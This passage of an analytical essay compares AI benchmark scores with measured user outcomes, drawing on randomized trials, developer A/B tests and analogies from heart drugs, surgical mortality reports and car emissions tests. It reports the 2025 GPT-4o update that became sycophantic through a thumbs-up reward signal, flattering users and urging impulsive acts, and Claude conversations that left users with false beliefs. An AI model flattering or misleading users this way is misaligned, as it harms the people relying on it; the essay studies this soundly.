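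This correlation is across questions, but a buyer usually wants to compare models. Chang and colleagues tested only two, and GPT-4o did better than Llama both alone and with users. Its lead was 25 points when the models worked alone, 9 with people who went straight to the chatbot, and 5 with people who first tried the question themselves. Users sometimes left out part of the question, which hurt the stronger model more because its score was higher to begin with. They also noticed some of the models' mistakes, which helped the weaker model more because it made more of them.

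Part of the mismatch came from how testers run the benchmark. Many leaderboards make the model answer with a single letter, without any reasoning. These scores differed from users' accuracy by 21 points on average. When the researchers let the models answer freely, as a chatbot would, the difference fell to 10 points. Test makers can remove about half of this error by making the same change, without recruiting participants.

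Researchers may need fewer trials if they can simulate users. Chang and colleagues trained a language model on some of the conversations from their study to behave like a participant, which raised the correlation between its predictions and real users' accuracy on new questions by over 20 points. But the Oxford team found that simulated patients didn't predict where real people would struggle. Simulated users probably have to be trained on data from real ones first, so they are unlikely to replace trials altogether.

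### Larger models and faster paid work

ChatBench tested only two models, so it can't show how strongly users' results depend on a model's ability. The economist Ali Merali studied this by randomly assigning professionals to different models. In the first experiment, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, the translators finished tasks 12.3% faster, received better grades for their work, and earned 16.1% more per minute, including bonuses for quality. Less skilled translators gained about four times as much as skilled ones.

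Models trained with more computing power generally score higher on benchmarks, so the experiment is good evidence that users did better as scores rose, at least in translation. If the effect is the same for each tenfold increase in computing power and "faster" means less time per task, a hundredfold increase would reduce the time by about 23% (1 − 0.877²). That would be a real gain for a translation agency, but it is modest for such a large increase in computing power.

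Those models are old, and translation suits language models unusually well. In a second experiment, from 2025, Merali had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do professional tasks with one of 13 models. Each year of progress in the models reduced task time by about 8%. The gains were larger for analysis and writing than for multi-step tasks that required the model to use tools, the kind that developers' newer tests emphasise.

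These results conflict with ChatBench less than they first appear to. In both, people did better with the better model, but the benefit was much smaller than the difference between the models themselves. A leaderboard can therefore rank models in the right order for users even if they would gain less from switching than the scores suggest. In METR's pilot the gain from a newer model was much larger, so how closely users' gains match the difference between models probably depends on how much of the task the model can do by itself.

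### An assistant in Kenyan clinics

A trial in a workplace comes closer to measuring lasting consequences. Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to study AI Consult, an assistant based on one of OpenAI's models. The assistant reads the clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes, and the clinician decides whether to act on the warning. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compares clinicians who had the assistant with colleagues who didn't, across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics.

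Independent physicians then reviewed the records of a sample of visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant than among those without it. But the researchers found no clear difference between the groups in how many patients said they weren't feeling better.

Most people who visit a primary-care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so even a useful assistant would change the outcome for only a few. The reviewers judged written records, and a clinician who gets warnings may write fuller notes, which would make errors look rarer than they are. OpenAI also had an interest in a good result. A study that followed patients for longer and focused on serious illness would better test whether fewer errors lead to better health.

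Product design is a likely reason the Kenyan clinicians benefited from AI and the Oxford participants didn't. AI Consult gets its facts from a trained clinician's notes, so it doesn't depend on a patient knowing which symptoms matter. It also interrupts clinicians when something seems wrong, so they don't have to think to ask.

### Simulated patients

Developers and researchers have made medical benchmarks more realistic. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians helped write the criteria for grading replies. A criterion might add points for telling the user to seek emergency care or subtract points for an invented dose. The model being tested writes the next reply, and another language model awards the points. This test is much closer to how people use chatbots than a licensing exam, and a model can earn points for asking for missing facts. But the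 user's side of the conversation is fixed in advance, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether a person would have understood or followed the reply.

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a system, MAI-DxO, that starts with little information about a case and has to ask questions and order tests before it gives a diagnosis. The Oxford models didn't need to gather facts this way when they worked alone. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials.

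These were simulated cases, though, and the study compared AI with physicians, so it doesn't measure how much better physicians would do with the system's help. Unlike real patients, simulated ones also don't forget symptoms or refuse tests. The 83% is strong evidence of the system's ability and a good reason to try it in hospitals. But the Kenyan study shows why patient outcomes matter, and neither HealthBench nor Microsoft's study reports any.

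### How few studies can test cause and effect

Education has a similar gap between performance and outcome, because a student can hand in a better essay with AI but learn less from writing it. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Education Week, 2026) reports on a Stanford review of 1,686 papers on AI in schools. Only 52 of them, about 3%, could test cause and effect. Many of the others presumably had different aims, such as describing how teachers use AI, so the low share doesn't mean the research was poor. But schools still have very little evidence on whether a product helps their pupils.

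In those 52 studies, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. A single score for the model couldn't reflect this difference, because the same model can explain a mathematics problem to one student and solve it for another. If the results depend on the subject, the students' age and how they use the product, 52 studies provide little evidence about each combination.

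Trials are rare partly because they are expensive. The programmers in METR's first trial spent about 490 hours on their tasks, so at $150 an hour their pay alone came to roughly $74,000. The resulting estimate had a margin of error 37 points wide, and a developer that reported outcomes routinely would need far more people to tell one product from the next. METR also expects such trials to become more expensive as AI improves, because the comparison group has to work without AI on tasks it could have done in a fraction of the time with AI.

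### Results that arrive after the model has gone

The Oxford trial appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, about 21 months after OpenAI released GPT-4o. METR's fixed-task pilot was much quicker, but by the time it came out, Anthropic had followed Fable 5 with versions 5.1 and 5.2. A buyer who wants evidence on the newest model will nearly always find test scores and no trial. The delay also lets developers answer a bad result by saying that their current model is better. They will often be right, but nobody can check until the next trial, which will also lag behind the newest models.

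A trial that shows why people failed is useful for longer than one that only measures how often they did. An estimate of an effect's size may be out of date within months, as METR's two trials suggest, but people's habits probably change less. There is no obvious reason why people should have become better at knowing which symptoms to mention or at judging how much time AI saves them, although a better product might ask about symptoms they leave out.

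Researchers could also link trials together by including one older model in each new trial. Suppose the next trial found that people with a new model were 1.6 times as fast as people with Fable 5. Since Fable 5 users were 1.8 times as fast as Opus 4.6 users, people with the new model would be about 2.9 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6, and no one would have to test those two models against each other. This method works only if the tasks stay much the same and the developer keeps the older model available after most customers have stopped paying for it.

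## Records of deployed products: what developers learn from their users

METR needed 16 paid programmers and several months for its first trial. A developer with a popular product can run a far larger experiment in days because it already has the users. In what companies call an A/B test, the developer gives a random group of users a new version of the model, leaves the rest on the old one, and compares what the two groups do.

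Suppose 5% of users click thumbs-down at least once a week. With a million users in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 0.03 percentage points, so the developer would probably notice a rise from 5% to 5.1%. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a million was 0.2% of them. No outside researcher can match that precision, but it is useful only if the developer measures the right thing.

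### What a developer can see

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company looks at in an A/B test: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. A developer's logs can also show whether someone came back the next week, rephrased a question, or left halfway through a task. Some of these are engagement metrics, which measure how much people use or approve of a product. Others come closer to measuring user outcomes, but all are ambiguous.

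| Record | Kind of measure | Good sign if | Bad sign if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return visits | Engagement | The product helped last time | The user has to keep fixing its mistakes |
| Thumbs-up, or choice between two answers | Engagement | The answer was right | The answer was wrong but pleasant |
| Same request in new words | Nearer an outcome | The user wants a second version | The first answer failed |
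| Abandoned task | Nearer an outcome | The user already had enough | The user gave up |
| Generated code still in use a month later | Nearest an outcome | The code works | Nobody has checked it since |

Even a count of messages is hard to interpret. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that the median chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of messages, while the median Claude Code session that produces one takes a single prompt. A developer that treated more messages as a sign of success would rate the Claude Code session lower, though the user may have got the same article with much less work.

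The logs for the tenant who asked about a deposit end before the landlord decides, so the developer would have to ask the tenant what happened.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, which had been in ChatGPT since May 2024. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

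The problem came partly from how OpenAI trains its models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

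A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward for an answer is

(1 − w) × main signal + w × thumbs signal,

where w is the weight on users' ratings. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on ratings, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With w at 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With w at 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The order changes when w passes one third, so two small adjustments that are each harmless could together teach the model to flatter.

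Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while and was researching related behaviour, but none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the test results, and released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

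The benchmarks and the user data were misleading in the same way here, so a measure based on users can favor the wrong behavior just as a test score can. A thumbs-up, like an Arena vote, records approval at the moment of reading. But OpenAI also found the problem by monitoring early use and reading feedback, within two days of the full release. The A/B test probably measured the wrong things, and OpenAI says it lacked the right signals.

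In a short first explanation on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Willison (2025) criticised that post as "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, of 2 May, as similar to a good engineering report on an outage. In the second post, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, and give more weight to expert testers. It also planned to try some versions on volunteers first and to publish known limitations even for small updates.

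These changes are sensible, but they let the taste of a few employees overrule the measured preferences of many users, and outsiders can't check when that is justified. Neither account includes the A/B test results or the weight given to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Counting requests

Most of what developers publish from their logs describes how people use their products. The best-known example is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI's economists and a Harvard economist. Software sorted the messages so that no researcher had to read them. By July 2025, about 10% of the world's adults had used ChatGPT, and over 70% of messages were unrelated to work. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, the sample was 1.58 million messages from adults with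 consumer accounts, so it leaves out the business accounts where a firm might look for savings.

The study also estimates user satisfaction by using a classifier to label each exchange good, bad or unknown based on the user's next message, according to Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*. By mid-2025, good exchanges outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one. The ratio was seven to one for self-expression but only about two to one for technical help, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). This doesn't necessarily mean that ChatGPT is better at self-expression, because users can tell more easily when technical help has failed. If their printer still doesn't work, they know at once and complain, but they have nothing to check the answer against when they share a worry.

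Users' direct ratings give the classifier some support. According to a passage quoted in Belshaw's *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*, both the ratings and the classifier showed higher quality for requests for information or advice than for other messages. But both measure approval. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* says that the product creates economic value by helping people decide, but this is an inference from what people ask, and nobody followed up on the decisions they made.

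News reports can present usage figures as evidence of benefit. Anthropic's June index found that 93% of conversations in its chat and office products produced an "artifact", such as an explanation, a report or a recipe. Free Press Journal's *AI Adoption Soars as Anthropic Report Highlights Productivity Gains, Learning Benefits* (2026) reported this as 93% of conversations "producing useful outcomes". Anthropic's classifier only identified what Claude had made, so even a wrong explanation counts as an artifact.

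For the same edition, Anthropic also surveyed users and linked about 9,700 replies to records of their sessions. Most respondents said AI had improved the speed (86%), scope (82%) and quality (69%) of their work. Users' own reports are closer to a measure of outcomes, but nobody checked them, and METR's programmers had misjudged their own speed by 39 percentage points. Only 12% of respondents were women, and about 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers.

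The survey also missed most people who had tried Claude and given up, because Anthropic excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period. Suppose 100 people try a product, 60 work faster with it, and 30 of the other 40 stop using it. A survey of the remaining 70 would find that 86% worked faster with it, compared with 60% of everyone who tried it.

How often people use AI for a task is also a poor guide to how much that task matters to them. In a later Anthropic study of 207,049 research sessions, data analysis was the most common use, at 33.7%, but the scientists surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

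Usage data can still improve benchmarks. The University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?* describes how two researchers used Anthropic's data on over four million prompts and a survey of Danish workers to identify the abilities people relied on. Reviewing a user's own work ranked second of six abilities, but as of May 2025 the researchers had found no benchmark for it. Tests of office work, such as GDPval, have appeared since, but test makers still need usage data to know which tasks to include.

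### A model's estimate of time saved

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) goes a step further and puts a number on the benefit. Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long a competent professional would have needed for each task without AI, and how long the user had spent with it. The saving is

1 − (time with AI / time without AI).

The tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average, and Claude estimated the average time saving at 80%. In the most extreme example, users took 11 minutes to prepare teaching material that Claude estimated would otherwise have taken 4.5 hours.

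Anthropic tested Claude's estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. The rank correlation between the estimates and the real times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. Anthropic calls this only slightly worse, and Claude had much less information than the developers. But the gap was wider (0.46 against 0.67) on a second measure, which uses the logarithms of the times. Claude also overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. The test covered only how long tasks take people, so it didn't measure how well Claude estimates the time a user spent with the AI.

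That second guess is weaker, because Claude can't see what happens after the chat. For example, Claude might estimate that a task takes 90 minutes without AI and 18 with it, a saving of 80%. If the user spends another 30 minutes checking and correcting the result, the saving falls to 47%. If the task would also have taken only an hour by hand, it falls to 20%. Anthropic acknowledges that its figures probably overstate the savings, and lists trials that found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, as well as losses. It still uses the estimates to calculate that AI could add 1.8% a year to growth in US labour productivity, assuming that the whole economy adopts it within ten years.

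METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) applies the method to programmers' sessions, but divides the time without AI by the time with it, so a saving of 80% becomes a factor of five. Later that year, METR studied Claude Code sessions in a pilot that Anthropic (2026) ran for outside researchers. METR compared Claude's estimates of how long the tasks would have taken without AI to the time they actually took with different models. Early results suggest that newer models save more time.

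This comparison between models is more trustworthy than the size of any one saving. If Claude overestimates the time without AI by 50% for every model, factors of 6 and 4.5 should be 4 and 3, but the newer model's factor is still a third larger. The error cancels only if people bring similar tasks to both models, and they may save their hardest work for the newer one.

A developer can also count what its own staff produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the company wrote more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts as AI agents spread. They also report that individual employees produced more as they took up new tools. A closed sale is a real result, and tracking the same person over time controls for differences between keen and reluctant users, but it doesn't by itself control for other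 changes over the same months. Demand for Claude was growing very fast, which would have helped Anthropic's salespeople whatever tools they used.

### Signs of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. The percentages in the table and the clinicians' verdicts on an updated GPT-5 come from that publication. The numbers of people are based on an assumed 800 million weekly users, about as many as ChatGPT had at the time.

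| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% |

The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that small changes in method could change the figures a lot. Rare events are hard to count because false alarms can outnumber real cases. If one conversation in 1,000 is a real emergency, a detector that catches 90% of emergencies and wrongly flags 0.1% of other conversations will flag about 1.9 conversations per 1,000. More than half of these will be false alarms, and the estimated rate will be nearly double the true one.

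The last column measures replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists read more than 1,800 of them and judged whether each was desirable. Any two of these experts agreed 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also estimates that replies in real use now break its guidelines 65% to 80% less often. Giving suicidal people fewer bad replies is clearly an improvement and may well have saved lives. But OpenAI's figures don't show how many people called the crisis line that ChatGPT suggested, or how they were doing a month later.

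### Conversations that users liked and later regretted

In *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic study with two outside researchers, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their values. In one pattern, Claude wrote complete romantic messages that people seemed to send word for word.

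Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those on software development.

These are a model's judgements of what might happen. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That standard is lenient, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation that humans didn't rate "severe". The researchers also found some evidence of actual harm in what users wrote. In 0.018% of conversations, people appeared to have acted on Claude's words against their own values, and some wrote things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think the true rate is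 higher, since few people return to a chatbot to say they regret what they did.

They then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, and to those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average where users seemed to have taken on moral judgements that weren't their own, or to have acted against their values, often with signs of regret. Developers can therefore use ratings to find harms that users notice, but may mistake unnoticed harms for successes.

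This fits the GPT-4o episode, but such ratings don't always distort training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, software that stands in for human judgement during training, on 360 invented conversations. The model neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged the risky replies.

### Goals for user benefit

A developer could attach an outcome measure to a new model, or set itself a target for how much users should gain. OpenAI set a goal of this kind in April 2025 when it promised to weight long-term satisfaction, but its post gives no target or method, and its longer account three days later doesn't mention the promise. In October, OpenAI published its results on distress as an *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) and said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future releases. These tests would check each new model for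 risks to users, but they score the model's replies rather than how users fare.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each took a step towards measuring user outcomes, but neither step measured them. OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time, and reported that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without them. This shows that the feature doesn't bother people, but not whether it protects them. In August, Anthropic offered $5 million for independent researchers to build open tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing, and said the industry was still working towards clear standards. If so, a developer that wanted to publish such a measure with its next model would first have to develop one.

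### The missing comparison

A change in how many users show signs of distress can have several causes. If the share of ChatGPT users with signs of suicidal intent fell from 0.15% to 0.10%, the product might have helped them, people in distress might have stopped confiding in it, or ChatGPT might have gained millions of new users who only use it for everyday tasks. Sharma and colleagues faced this problem when they found that risky conversations had become more common during 2025 among the conversations that users rated. The rise began around the time new Claude models were released, but users may also have become more open, or they may have had less reason to rate ordinary conversations as models made fewer basic mistakes.

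An A/B test solves part of the problem by assigning versions to users at random. It can't show how having ChatGPT affects people, since both groups have it. Few users would agree to give it up, as METR found with its programmers. A developer could instead delay a new feature for a random group and ask both groups some weeks later what they had finished, learned or regretted. This would provide a fair comparison and a result checked with users, at little extra cost.

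Outsiders would still see only what the developer chose to release. With millions of users, luck matters less than it does on Arena, but an update may raise ratings while reducing how much users learn, and the developer can choose to report only the ratings. The public normally never hears about an A/B test that stops a bad update. Developers do publish some unflattering results, such as the figures on distress and on thumbs-up ratings, but OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update only after it had to withdraw it.

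Anthropic acknowledges that when developers analyze their own data, they often study the questions that interest them. In a pilot that partly addresses this problem, it let METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford use roughly 250,000 conversations each to study questions of their own. The groups are allowed to publish results that embarrass Anthropic, but the company kept the right to review their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy.

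Claude answered the researchers' questions about each conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. Since nobody could read the conversations, a badly worded question could produce a misleading category without anyone noticing. The groups first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on conversations with Claude, whose users bring it different kinds of work.

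## Experience in other fields where outcomes replaced or joined test results

### Heart drugs that passed the wrong test

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. People with many of these beats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. A heart monitor shows within days whether a drug suppresses the beats, but finding out whether the drug prevents deaths takes hundreds of patients and many months. The extra beats served as a proxy for the risk of death, much as a benchmark score serves as a proxy for usefulness.

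According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved one of these drugs, flecainide, in 1985 for a more serious rhythm disorder. There were already signs that it could itself cause irregular rhythms, especially in people with heart disease. In 1987 a US public research institute began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to find out whether suppressing the extra beats saved lives. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* describes how doctors first gave patients the drugs openly to find those who responded, then randomly assigned the responders to a drug or a placebo without doctor or patient knowing which.

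The researchers stopped giving flecainide and a similar drug, encainide, in April 1989. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Patients also did worse on a third drug, moricizine. In the first two weeks, 17 of the 665 who took it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of the 660 who didn't.

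The test results were accurate, and nobody had cheated. The drugs did suppress the extra beats in the patients who entered the trial, so an audit of the heart recordings would not have revealed the problem. Extra beats were linked to sudden death, but that link didn't show that suppressing them with a drug would remove the danger. Narrow training for a benchmark can likewise raise an AI model's score without making the model more useful.

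### What a stand-in measure needs

The FDA still approves many drugs on stand-in measures, which it calls surrogate endpoints, but it distinguishes between them by the strength of the evidence. For ordinary approval, it needs a biological reason to expect the measure to predict the outcome, and clinical evidence that changing the measure changes the outcome. Blood pressure qualifies because trials of several kinds of drug have found that lowering it prevents strokes. If a measure is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, the FDA can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease, and the company normally has to run a further trial to confirm the benefit. Since 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to require that trial to be under way before approval.

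Few AI benchmarks would meet the standard for ordinary approval. Merali's experiment with translators comes fairly close to the right kind of evidence, but it linked users' results to the computing power used in training rather than to a benchmark score, and covered only one occupation.

AI researchers also have less time to run trials than medical researchers do, because both the product and its users may have changed by the time a trial ends. Flecainide is the same molecule today as it was in 1989, so doctors can still use the trial's results. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues, however, that doctors have applied those results too widely, to people with heart conditions that the trial didn't study.

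Deaths are also easy to count, and the drugs caused many. If the drugs had raised the death rate only from 3.5% to 4%, the trial would have needed about 23,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the harm. Many effects of AI are probably no larger than that. A large developer has enough users to detect them but may have little reason to look. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses Holman's argument that the drug industry's financial interests had badly biased the evidence on these heart drugs.

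### Published death rates for heart surgery

In December 1990, New York's health department began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both that November. Hospitals had to take part.

The first results looked excellent, with New York's death rate from bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were, falling by 41% between 1989 and 1992. The state's records covered all 57,187 people who had only this operation at its 30 heart-surgery hospitals, so a hospital couldn't improve its figure by leaving out bad results. Hannan, Kumar and colleagues analysed these records in *The Decline in Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery Mortality in New York*. Other studies found that some poorly rated hospitals changed how they worked and that highly rated ones gained patients.

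But these figures covered only people who had surgery. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the published rates, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) therefore also studied heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons have almost no influence over who arrives at the hospital with a heart attack, because it is an emergency.

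The researchers used insurance records from 1987 to 1994 for nearly 1.8 million elderly heart attack patients and about a million elderly bypass patients. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania after publication with changes in other states over the same years. They used hospital spending in the previous year as a rough measure of how ill patients had been beforehand. Between 1990 and 1994, this spending fell by 7% among bypass patients in the two states and hardly changed elsewhere. Among heart attack patients, it rose by similar amounts in the two states and elsewhere, so the population wasn't getting healthier.

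The table shows, in percentage points, the changes that Dranove and colleagues attribute to publication. They assume that publication began to affect care in New York in 1991 and in Pennsylvania in 1993.

| Elderly patients | Died within a year | Back in hospital with heart failure within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Had bypass surgery | −1.17 | +0.14 |
| Had a heart attack | +0.45 | +0.50 |
| Had a heart attack, not in hospital the year before | +0.37 | −0.20 |
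| Had a heart attack, in hospital the year before | +0.35 | +2.07 |

Only the fall in deaths after surgery and the three heart failure figures for heart attack patients are too large to be due to chance. Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall in deaths to the choice of healthier patients, although anyone who looked only at bypass patients would have concluded that publication saved lives. Heart attack patients had more bypasses after publication, but all the extra operations went to people who hadn't been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients had fewer of the procedures that open arteries without surgery, and they returned with heart failure more often.

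Surgeons may still have improved. Only 16% of elderly heart attack patients had a bypass in 1994, so a real fall of 1.17 points in deaths after surgery would have lowered the death rate for all heart attack patients by only about 0.2 points. The study couldn't have detected a change that small. Sicker patients also became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals, which suggests publication helped match some of them with better care. The data end within four years of the first reports, before weak surgeons had much time to improve or stop performing bypasses.

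### Why risk adjustment wasn't enough

The two states had expected surgeons to worry about taking difficult cases, and they used risk adjustment to make the comparison fair. A statistical model estimates each patient's risk of death from recorded facts such as age and diabetes. The usual calculation is

adjusted death rate = (actual rate / expected rate) × state average.

Suppose the state's average death rate is 3%. A surgeon who loses 4% of patients when the model predicted 5% gets an adjusted rate of 2.4%. One who loses 2% when the model predicted 2% gets an adjusted rate of 3%, and so ranks lower despite having a lower actual death rate.

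Risk adjustment can use only what is in the database, but surgeons know more about their patients than the database records. In a hypothetical example, the model predicts that 3% of diabetic patients will die, but a surgeon can tell that three-quarters of them have a 2% risk and the rest a 6% risk. By declining the higher-risk patients, the surgeon reduces the adjusted death rate by a third without operating any better.

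Surgeons also have reasons to avoid sick patients even when the risk adjustment is right on average. Dranove and colleagues point out that skill may matter most in difficult cases, so a weak surgeon who takes only easy ones is hard to tell from a good one. Surgeons can also have a bad year by chance. If a surgeon has 100 patients, each with a 3% risk of dying, there is about an 8% chance that at least six will die, twice the expected number. If a bad year can ruin a surgeon's reputation and a good one adds little to it, refusing risky patients is safer.

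AI developers rarely turn customers away, but they have other ways to improve a published success rate. A developer could have its model decline difficult medical questions, or count only people who finished a task. Dranove and colleagues suggest that reporting on everyone with an illness, rather than only those who had an operation, would leave less room for selecting patients. For AI, this would mean counting everyone who tried to use the product for a problem, including those who gave up. Adjusting for differences between users would probably be harder than for differences between patients, because a chatbot's developer often doesn't know whether the user is a beginner or how hard the task is.

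Old results are also less useful for AI than for surgery. New York's reports covered operations from the previous year, but patients could usually still choose the same surgeon. An equivalent report on AI would mostly describe models that customers had stopped using, though it might show which developers' products tended to serve people well.

### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

A car's official carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions come from a laboratory test in which the car follows a set driving pattern on rollers. The European Union (EU) introduced binding limits based on this test in 2009. Official emissions had been falling by about 1% a year, and then fell by about 3% a year.

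Much of that progress appeared only in laboratory tests. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) compared official values with fuel records and road tests for about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. Most of the researchers worked for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. On average, cars built in 2001 emitted 8% more on the road than in the test, and those built in 2017 emitted 39% more. Official emissions fell by 30% over that period, but estimated road emissions fell by only 10%. The limits may well have helped to reduce emissions, but buyers of new cars were paying about €400 a year more for fuel than expected from the official figures.

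The gap grew mostly because carmakers used the test's loopholes and tolerances. For example, they gave laboratories lower figures for air and rolling resistance than independent testers measured. This resembles training a model for a benchmark, since both can improve the result without breaking a rule. The practice also put carmakers that reported realistic figures at a disadvantage. The gap stopped growing after 2015, possibly because carmakers had met that year's target early and were under less pressure, though fewer diesel sales and closer public scrutiny may also have contributed.

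Volkswagen installed software in diesel cars that recognised an official test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014), engineers at West Virginia University, drove three diesel cars on American roads with portable measuring equipment. Two were Volkswagens. One emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). About 590,000 vehicles sold in the United States had the software, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, and the company agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

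Tests of three cars were enough to raise the alarm about Volkswagen because the difference between laboratory and road emissions was so large. A small study of AI users could likewise expose a product that fails badly in normal use, even if it couldn't show which of two good products was better. The Llama 4 model Meta entered on Arena also performed differently from the version it released, but Meta had labelled the entry experimental, whereas Volkswagen hid its test-detecting software from regulators.

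### When the road test counts

Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass a road test for nitrogen oxides as well as a more realistic laboratory test. The road limit is the laboratory limit multiplied by a factor that allows for measurement error. The factor was 2.1 at first, then 1.43, and has been 1.1 since September 2023. For a diesel car with a laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, the road limit has fallen from 168 to 88.

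The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) reports road tests of 117 cars. All of the roughly 90 approved under the new rules met their limits, while older diesels emitted up to several grams per kilometre. The centre is part of the European Commission, which prepared the rules, but TU Dresden (2025) reached a similar conclusion from roadside measurements of passing cars. Results were less favourable in Edinburgh and Glasgow, where measured diesel emissions fell by an average of 60% after the change but most of the newer cars still emitted too much.

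Road tests measure a vehicle's emissions, not their effects on health. ICCT (2017) estimated that excess nitrogen oxides from diesel vehicles caused 1,100 deaths in the United States in 2015, but nobody can identify the victims or the vehicles responsible. Regulators could act without counting the deaths because they had good evidence that nitrogen oxides were harmful. AI researchers could similarly test products in normal use when the final benefit is too diffuse to measure, but they have much weaker evidence about which results in a chat lead to lasting benefits.

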